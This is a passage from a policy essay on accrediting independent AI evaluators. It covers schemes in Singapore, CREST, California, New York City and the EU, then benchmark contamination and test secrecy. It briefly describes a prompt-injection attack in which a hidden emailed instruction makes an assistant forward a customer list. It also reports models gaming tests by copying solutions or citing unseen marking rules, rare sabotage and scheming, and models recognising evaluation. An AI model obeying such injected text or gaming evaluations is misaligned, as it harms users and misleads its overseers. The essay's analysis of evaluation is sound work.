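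Evaluators in poorer countries face obstacles that a fee waiver would not remove. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects and the role of ten government institutes in three joint international tests. The African participants often supplied data, languages and test tasks, while outside institutions controlled the computing power and the evaluation rules. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili. The published record doesn't show them running any of the models. The paper relies on documents, so it could have missed work that nobody wrote up.

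Wealth does not fully explain this division of labour. The paper found a similar split among the mostly rich members of the international network, where the institutes that led a test also ran the models. It cites the EU's AI Office as an example of an organisation that ran tests others had designed.

An accreditation body that asked applicants for a record of complete evaluations would turn the Kenyan researchers away. Without accreditation, they would then struggle to get the access they needed to build such a record. The public would lose too, because the remaining evaluators might be unable to tell whether a model was good at defrauding people in Kiswahili.

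It would help to accredit groups for narrow scopes, such as designing and checking fraud tests in particular languages, without requiring them to own a computing cluster. The body could charge fees in proportion to income and get the rest of its funding from large developers, for whom the cost of outside assessment is minimal, according to the European think tank interface. The form of support also matters. The African study treats grants as fully under the evaluator's control but free computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

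A well-designed scheme might even help new evaluators enter the field. Developers now choose evaluators they have heard of, but an unknown group that found 18 of the 20 planted faults could show its skill without relying on contacts. Unaccredited researchers should also remain free to test models and publish what they find. California's registration rule leaves most of this freedom intact, because it applies only to assessments that companies need in order to comply with state law.

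Whether accreditation excludes some evaluators depends mainly on how the scheme is designed, and avoiding exclusion costs money. Timing also matters a little, because an accrediting body that started today would probably base its idea of a normal evaluator on the few well-known organisations in America and Britain.

### Whether governments should do the testing

Some tests may be too important to leave to private evaluators, even accredited ones. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems for high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and used them to develop a three-step method for deciding which work should go to public bodies and which to private ones.

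The first step is to judge how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if the information is sensitive, checking the company's claims is costly, the risks are uncertain, and a failure could badly harm outsiders. Across the nine cases, public bodies were more involved when audits were more critical. In aviation, the government takes a large part in designing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio-frequency devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors, which is close to accreditation.

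The second step concerns efficiency. When an audit is less critical, it makes more sense to use whoever already has the staff, skills and access, or can acquire them most easily. The third step combines the first two to match each part of the audit with a suitable auditor. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle most audits of governance and security, as well as black-box tests.

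The biology trial scores high on all four measures of criticality. A government institute might therefore write the hundred questions and judge the results, while an accredited firm recruited the sixty volunteers and supervised the sessions. The firm could also check whether the developer's managers had followed their own release policy, since it could do that without seeing any hazardous material.

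This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a system works best when its auditors suit the kind of risk involved. Their nine cases cannot show that public testing makes aircraft safer, or that it would make AI safer.

Governments may also lack enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. One such body could hire much of the field's existing workforce if it could match private salaries.

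The Federation of American Scientists also argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation therefore expects more partisan influence on agencies, and proposes that they oversee accredited private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. A government might also be lenient with a company it saw as a national champion. However, public testers avoid one of the pressures on private evaluators because they do not need developers' fees.

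The case for government testing is an argument against letting private evaluators make the final judgment on the gravest risks. Governments that tested models themselves would still need contractors for some of the work and private auditors for most of the rest, and accreditation could help them choose. Government testers can also misjudge a model, so they could take the same proficiency tests as everyone else.

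## Existing AI schemes and whether workable thresholds can be written yet

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. Few schemes existed then to check that complaint against, but there are more now. Singapore and the cybersecurity body CREST have accredited their first AI testing firms, California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and New York City has had three years of compulsory audits by unvetted auditors. The schemes differ in what they require evaluators to prove and in how much of it can be measured.

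### Singapore and CREST

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) to help businesses find competent testers. The foundation had found that businesses struggled to do so because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). The programme accredited its first five firms on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

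AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the official pre-launch description, lists five criteria. Only the first concerns skill at testing. The foundation checks an applicant's claims about its testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The other four are a relevant track record combined with a commitment to do business in Singapore, sound finances, the capacity to deliver, and a business description that matches what the firm can do. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, gives much the same list for the programme as launched.

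Sound finances help assure a client that a tester can finish the job, but they are not evidence that the tester's results are right. The description gives no pass mark for the technical check. It also sets no criterion for independence, so a firm could apparently qualify while earning most of its income from one developer. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) quotes the foundation's aim of a "meaningful and practical bar", but outsiders cannot tell how high that bar is.

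The foundation charges no application or accreditation fees, which helps small firms and means that approving applicants brings it no fee income. It still has an interest in approving them, because it wants to enlarge the market and introduces accredited firms to possible customers. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms must reapply under the current criteria. The pre-launch description contains no rule for withdrawing accreditation sooner.

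The AI Verify Foundation says accreditation means that a firm has shown it can assess a documented set of risks, but does not guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe. The assessment does not cover risks that emerge later, changes to the system after the test, differences between the test and real use, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that firms are accredited for specific competencies and not for every type of AI system.

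AI TAP is for firms that test applications, such as a bank's chatbot. It grew out of a project that, according to GovInsider, tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. The published criteria contain little about work such as measuring whether an unreleased model could help novices with a dangerous biology task.

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has a narrower scheme. *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes CREST's new accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and ways of evaluating AI risks, and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Applicants must already hold CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses) or apply for both together.

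These firms look for attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, a tester might email a company's AI assistant a hidden instruction to forward the customer list. CREST expects testers to examine the whole system, not just the model, because the damage in this case depends on what the assistant can open and send. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists the first four firms to qualify: Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the United Kingdom; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore.

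A successful attack is easy to verify. If the customer list arrives in the tester's inbox, the client can see that the assistant has a flaw. When a test finds no flaws, the result is much harder to judge, because the system may be secure or the tester may be poor. Clients most need accreditation in this case, but CREST's review of methods and staff is only indirect evidence of the tester's skill.

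CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Compare the Cloud that its members had asked for the scheme because their clients wanted to see credentials in AI testing. This demand is a good sign that the accreditation is useful. But CREST depends on its members, so it has some reason to set a standard most of them can meet.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning that they have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires auditors to register.

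The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable measures, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses.

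The law sets no minimum score for any of this. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, so two IVOs could measure the same risk in ways that can't be compared unless the agency sets common tests. The criteria also refer to AI systems "in operation", which leaves it unclear whether skill at testing unreleased models would count.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that tie the payment to the result. It must also have no operational or management dependence on the company, which could be hard for evaluators of frontier models to achieve. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. An evaluator that could not afford such an inquiry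 without the developer's credits arguably depends on the developer, even if its earnings are not tied to its findings.

By the same deadline, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failures to follow standards, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The agency must publish its criteria. Each IVO must also send the agency and the Legislature an annual report summarising its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

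Legislators dropped a more ambitious plan from an early draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves. It would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This removes much of the danger that official approval would shield careless developers.

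Under the other plan, a commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have produced minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. Under the law as signed, the agency will instead convene working groups to help it identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the rules for their own examiners. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

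AB 1405 has more force because, from 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The biology trial would probably not count unless the developer needed it to show that such a control worked.

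Registration involves no test of competence. An auditor gives its contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. An earlier draft of the law required the procedure to be detailed enough for a third party to judge whether the auditor followed recognised industry standards, and required documents to substantiate any claims about accuracy. The final law requires only references to the standards the auditor applies and a description of the basis for its claims. The auditor may redact trade secrets from both, and outsiders must take most of these statements on trust.

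The rules on conflicts of interest are more exact. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. People may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are working on its audit. The final law omits the earlier ban on accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, so an auditor could apparently accept one the day after the audit ended.

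The law is much vaguer about competence. An audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge, and auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. That is reasonable for independence, because accountants have long had to manage conflicts of interest, but less reassuring for AI expertise, where the state would be relying on accountants' general duty not to take on work beyond their competence.

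The agency will publish auditors' registration details, with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors. The audit report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor for a violation after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

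Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a more complex system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best with a standard or a defined set of expectations, which California still has to identify.

### Other American laws and pledges

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from January 2028, before anyone has settled who is competent to do them. California's criteria for IVOs are due the same month, and its registry may not open until a year later. Developers in Illinois could use the Californian designation as a guide when choosing an auditor, but the first audits will probably begin before California has designated many IVOs, if any.

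Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of licensing, so it sets no requirements for evaluators yet. In Congress, the Great American AI Act is still a draft. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, according to CIO Dive, although it called California's laws a step in the right direction.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks its signatories to hire outside assessors sooner than any of these laws do, but, as Desai complained, it does not define who qualifies.

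### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires audits without accrediting auditors. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they do not require auditors to show any skill.

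The required measurement is quite precise. For each group of candidates, the auditor calculates the share that the software selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum, so software cannot fail the audit. The ratio also needs some interpretation, because with groups of 100, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the software treated men and women identically.

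*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, examined how employers responded to Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or fewer than 5 per cent, and the required notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

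Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for another 2024 study, *Auditing Work*, and found wide disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor and what a proper audit involved. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

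Accreditation could have settled the disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor, and an accreditation body might have noticed that audits varied widely in quality. But accreditation would not have made employers admit that the law covered them, given auditors the data they needed or improved the city's inspections. New York's experience therefore supports the claim that compulsory audits need more than an independence rule, but without a comparable city that has accredited auditors, we can't tell how much difference accreditation would have made.

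### Europe's assessors

The European Union relies on notified bodies, organisations that a member state designates to check products before they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and of that provider's competitors. It must also have competent staff, suitable security, liability insurance and procedures for protecting confidential information. Applicants can support their claim to meet these requirements with a certificate from the national accreditation body or with other documents. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the European Commission publishes a list of designated bodies.

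Notified bodies review the provider's quality management and technical documents, may ask for the training data, and must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can examine the trained model. But under the Act, most high-risk AI systems do not go to a notified body. Providers of systems for hiring, education or credit scoring assess their own compliance. The main exceptions are AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and certain biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by features such as their faces.

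The Act does not set a pass mark for these assessments either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details largely to technical standards, which the European standards bodies have taken longer than planned to write. Even a competent notified body may therefore still have to decide for itself whether a system with a 2 per cent error rate is accurate enough.

Frontier models come under different rules, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers follow them. Under the code, external evaluators are adequately qualified if they have significant expertise in the relevant risk, as well as skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable security and agree to keep commercially sensitive information confidential. The requirements are sensible, but the developer decides who meets them.

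A developer that has signed the code can also do without an external evaluator if its model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If a developer rejected the biology evaluator as unqualified, no accreditation body could contradict it. An official list of qualified evaluators would make that excuse harder to use.

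The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The government thought professional certification was the most promising place to start, because the field lacked the settled standards needed to accredit firms. It planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as first steps. Certifying individuals would not, however, prevent their firms from giving them too little time or softening their conclusions.

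### Certificates for AI management

One type of AI accreditation is already well established, but it doesn't involve testing models. A company can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and accreditation bodies assess the firms that issue these certificates. The Singapore Accreditation Council launched its scheme in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, followed with a pilot and has described its accreditation of BSI as the first in an emerging field. BSI is also accredited by the Dutch body RvA.

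UKAS counted seven certifiers in its first group and 12 more applying. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. BSI has an interest in distinguishing accredited from unaccredited competitors, but the warning is plausible because anyone can issue a certificate. However, accreditation in this market shows only that a certifier can audit management systems competently.

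A company with a dangerous model and excellent records could still get a certificate. The *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) of UL, a large American certifier, state that a certificate does not guarantee the performance or outcomes of any AI system. UL carries out later checks, but these concern whether the company's processes still meet the requirements.

The word "accredited" can therefore mislead buyers. In Singapore, it could describe a firm that the AI Verify Foundation has approved to test chatbots for particular risks or one that the Singapore Accreditation Council has approved to certify management systems. A buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot leaks customers' data would need the first kind.

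### Where pass marks are possible

The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What an evaluator must show | Who decides | What becomes public | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI TAP | Testing skill against guidelines, track record, finances and capacity | AI Verify Foundation | Criteria and names of accredited firms | Expires after 12 months unless renewed |
| CREST's AI security testing | Expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and sound evidence | CREST | Names of accredited firms | CREST can discipline members that break its code of conduct |
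| California's SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration details, with no test of competence | Government Operations Agency | Registration details | Removal for violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No official approval needed | The developer | Summaries of audits | No approval to lose |
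| White House accord | Undefined | The developer | The companies' pledges | No approval to lose |
| EU notified bodies | Competence, independence, security and insurance | A national authority | List of designated bodies | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Expertise in the risk, experience of testing, security and confidentiality | The developer | Summaries of some developers' reports | No approval to lose |
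| Accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 | Competence to audit management systems | An accreditation body such as UKAS | Names of accredited certifiers | Suspension or withdrawal |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Independence only | The employer | Summary of each audit | No approval to lose |
| Virginia's HB 797, the Great American AI Act draft and the UK roadmap | No requirements in force | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

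None of these schemes has published a minimum score for evaluators on an AI test with a known answer. They rely on documents, experience and reviews of procedures. Exact thresholds do exist for independence, such as California's 12-month rule for former employees and its ban on payment by result. An auditor's employment history is much easier to check than her ability to notice a dangerous flaw.

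An accreditation body could already set a pass mark for some kinds of testing, though. Biometrics is the clearest example. To test face recognition software, an evaluator runs pairs of photographs through it and counts how often it matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. The test's organiser knows who is in each photograph, so it can check the evaluator's figures exactly. Bias audits like New York's are similar, since any competent auditor should calculate the same impact ratio from the same records.

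Security testing also allows measurable thresholds. CREST's older exams for individual penetration testers include practical work on systems whose flaws the examiners know. CREST could do the same for AI by building an assistant with, say, ten prompt injection vulnerabilities and requiring firms to find eight.

Tests that score a language model's answers are a harder case, because evaluators can reasonably choose different prompts, settings and scoring methods. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Enterprise Singapore expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. With a common method, an accreditation body could fairly compare evaluators' scores with a reference value, though this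 would measure only how well they run a test, not whether they can choose the right questions.

BSI's new assurance schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). An accreditation body could set a pass mark for biometrics today and for parts of language model performance fairly soon. Risk management mostly requires judgement, so the body could compare several auditors' conclusions from the same records, but there would often be no known right answer to compare them with.

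Human uplift trials are further from having a pass mark, because the organiser would first need a model whose uplift it already knew. Measuring that uplift to within a tenth of a standard deviation would take roughly 770 volunteers in each group, compared with thirty in the biology case. The organiser could test the graders by giving them plans that a panel of experts had already marked, but it would have no affordable way to check whether the evaluator could design and run a whole trial that gave the right answer.

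Tests for sabotage and scheming have a different problem, which is that the behaviour may be rare. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, an evaluator that watches it do 1,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Failing evaluators that missed it would mostly punish them for bad luck. The organiser could train a model to misbehave more often, but then the test might be too easy.

The objection that accreditation is premature therefore holds for many of the tests that matter most for frontier models, but it is much weaker for biometrics, bias statistics and application security. SB 813 does not require California's agency to designate IVOs for every kind of assessment at once, so the agency could first write criteria for security tests of AI applications and leave biological uplift until later.

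## Whether publishing evaluation material spoils the tests

A pass mark means little if the people taking the test have seen the answers. Apart from the risk of releasing hazardous content, this is evaluators' main reason for keeping test material secret. There is now good evidence that publication often damages tests, but how much depends on what evaluators publish and how careful developers are.

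### How publication distorts a score

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways published questions can reach a model's training data. A developer's web crawler may collect the test's own files, or it may collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Someone may put similar questions into a dataset for the later stages of training. Or a developer may include the questions on purpose to get a higher score. Taking the test offline doesn't help much, because people quickly copy new tests to other sites, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. Even a test behind a login can leak indirectly, for instance when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one.

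Developers can also spoil a test without training on its questions. When a test is well known, they try many techniques and keep the ones that raise scores on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this can happen in good faith, and that the techniques gradually come to suit the test instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

Once a jailbreak from a safeguard test is published, the developer learns exactly which prompt to block and may block it without fixing the flaw that made it work.

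Leaked questions can make a score too high or too low. Suppose a model could answer half of a set of 100 questions without having seen them, and 30 of them have leaked. It gets those 30 right from memory and half of the other 70, so it scores 65 per cent instead of 50. But if the questions test a dangerous skill and the developer has trained the model to refuse the 30 leaked ones, it scores 35 per cent.

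Suppose that 20 of an evaluator's 100 attack prompts get past a model's safeguards. Thirty of the prompts become public and the developer patches them one by one, which stops about six of the 20 successful attacks. The evaluator then measures a failure rate of about 14 per cent, which makes the system look safer than it is, because an attacker who writes new prompts of the same kind still succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the developer had fixed the underlying flaw, the improvement would be real, but the evaluator would need fresh prompts to confirm it.

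### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing models' scores on a public test with their scores on a newly written equivalent. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems that matched the public test GSM8K, and found that some models did worse on the new problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, and advised other developers to stop too. The test consists of 500 tasks taken from public software projects, and developers had routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original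 programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI's other reason was that many tasks were faulty. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole test. The two problems made each other worse. One task's hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not explicitly ask for but which GPT-5.2 had learned about in training from the software's release notes. OpenAI did not estimate how much such information raised scores overall.

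Qin, Xie and colleagues come closer to an estimate in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). They studied four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval.

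Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores on 20 tests, marking every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. This probably overstates the effect of training on test questions, because ERNIE might have solved some of the reproduced ones anyway. But it also misses any questions that a model trained on and did not reproduce.

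Two of the other models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, lost only about 1.5 points each. DeepSeek's model reproduced just 9 per cent of HumanEval, which had been public since 2021. So publication doesn't always ruin a test, and some developers seem to keep most test questions out of their training data. But a reader who sees only the original scores cannot tell which developers do this.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how leaked answers affect scores. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right one depend on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Models that had not seen these facts therefore scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Seeing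 the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks made little difference to the gain. The gain varied too much to use as a standard correction for other tests.

Near-copies can be as harmful as exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", problems worded differently from a test question but with the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a harder programming test.

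They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. It did not improve on a related test, but that test was so hard for Olmo 3 that it might not have shown a gain. The score on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when near-copies were mixed in at about the rate found in real training data. The effects were smaller on other tests.

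This finding weakens the check that ISED suggests, which compares a model's scores on the public and secret parts of a test. In the MuSR experiment, scores on both halves rose together, so the comparison would not have revealed a problem.

There is also evidence that developers tune models to particular tests. Qin and colleagues repeated a study that made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 75.8 to 62.5. The changes may have lowered scores partly by making some tasks harder. It is more difficult to explain why, on nine of 63 tasks in another test, Kimi appeared to mention marking rules it had never been shown, when its predecessor did so on only one.

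### Partial remedies and their limits

Evaluators can plant canary text in their test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends this, along with password protection. However, a canary works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the test includes it. A blog post that explains the answer to one question probably won't include it. Other filters also miss many near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' published filtering methods on the near-copies they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

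Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions, as the public tests LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. New questions can't be in the training data of an already finished model, but they may closely resemble old ones. They may also be harder or easier, which makes it difficult to compare this year's model with last year's. For the biology evaluation, specialists would have to write and check a hundred new questions each time.

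The research institute Epoch AI has built *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test with no answer key to leak. It uses 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, and a computer checks the proofs. But in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems. Developers may train later models on those proofs, so Epoch AI will need a supply of unsolved problems.

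An evaluator could also delay publication until it retires a test. Critics could then check the questions without spoiling a test still in use, but they would find mistakes too late to affect the decision to release a model. If the next test used the same format, the old questions would also be good practice material for it. Some of the biology answers would still be too dangerous to publish.

The most common remedy is a private held-out set, which the evaluator never publishes. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, uses one and publishes only a few examples that are not part of the live test. The main difficulty is size. If a model scores 50 per cent on 50 private questions, the margin of error is about 14 points either way:

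1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

Two hundred questions would halve the margin of error to 7 points, and 800 would halve it again. Comparing scores on private and public questions is even less precise. With 50 of each, and scores near 50 per cent, an evaluator could confidently rule out chance only if the gap were at least about 20 points, nearly twice the largest effect in Singh's experiment.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies five ways for a model to get answers without using the skill under test, and argues that keeping the test questions secret blocks only one of them, training on those questions. The model may still have trained on the documents the questions came from, or learned how an event turned out when the test asks for a forecast. It may also have seen so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern, or it may find the answers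 during the test.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is measuring. If the biology model reproduces an answer from a published paper, that isn't evidence that it can reason about biology. But the answer could still give a novice the same dangerous help as one the model had reasoned out, so an evaluator measuring that risk would be right to count it.

Models finding answers during the test is a growing problem because they now use tools and search the web. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, stopped using SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can remove such records, cut off internet access and read transcripts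 of what the model did. They have to do this every time they run the test, so a well-designed test can still give a bad result in a particular run.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which can change their behaviour even on questions that have never leaked.

### How running a test reveals it

Even if an evaluator publishes nothing, it usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this risk as the reason the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their most secret questions.

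Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other has good reason to protect. The biology evaluator may need a version of the model without refusals, but the developer worries that this version will leak. The developer may want to know what the evaluator is doing on its systems, but the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator.

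A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them. It should also forbid using them to choose between versions of a model, because a developer that tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best score is fitting the model to the test, even without training on the questions. The evaluator will find it hard to check whether the developer is following these terms, and the developer could break them by accident if logs containing the questions ended up in a training dataset. But if a whistleblower reports a breach, the evaluator can still enforce the contract.

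Technical methods could reduce the need for such promises. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The developer would load the encrypted model, the evaluator would load the encrypted questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Cryptography can also let a computer process questions without decrypting them, but this is still far too slow for large models. Trials so far, such as OpenMined's, have covered only small systems.

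Even a perfect enclave would need careful rules about what it releases. If it released only a score, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had refused to answer or the marking software had failed, so the evaluator should get the full transcripts too. The developer also couldn't see what people were asking a model that has no refusals, and might reasonably accept this only for evaluators that an accreditation body had checked for security.

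### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when the secrecy around a test extends beyond its problems to who can see them. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper but did not say that OpenAI could see the problems.

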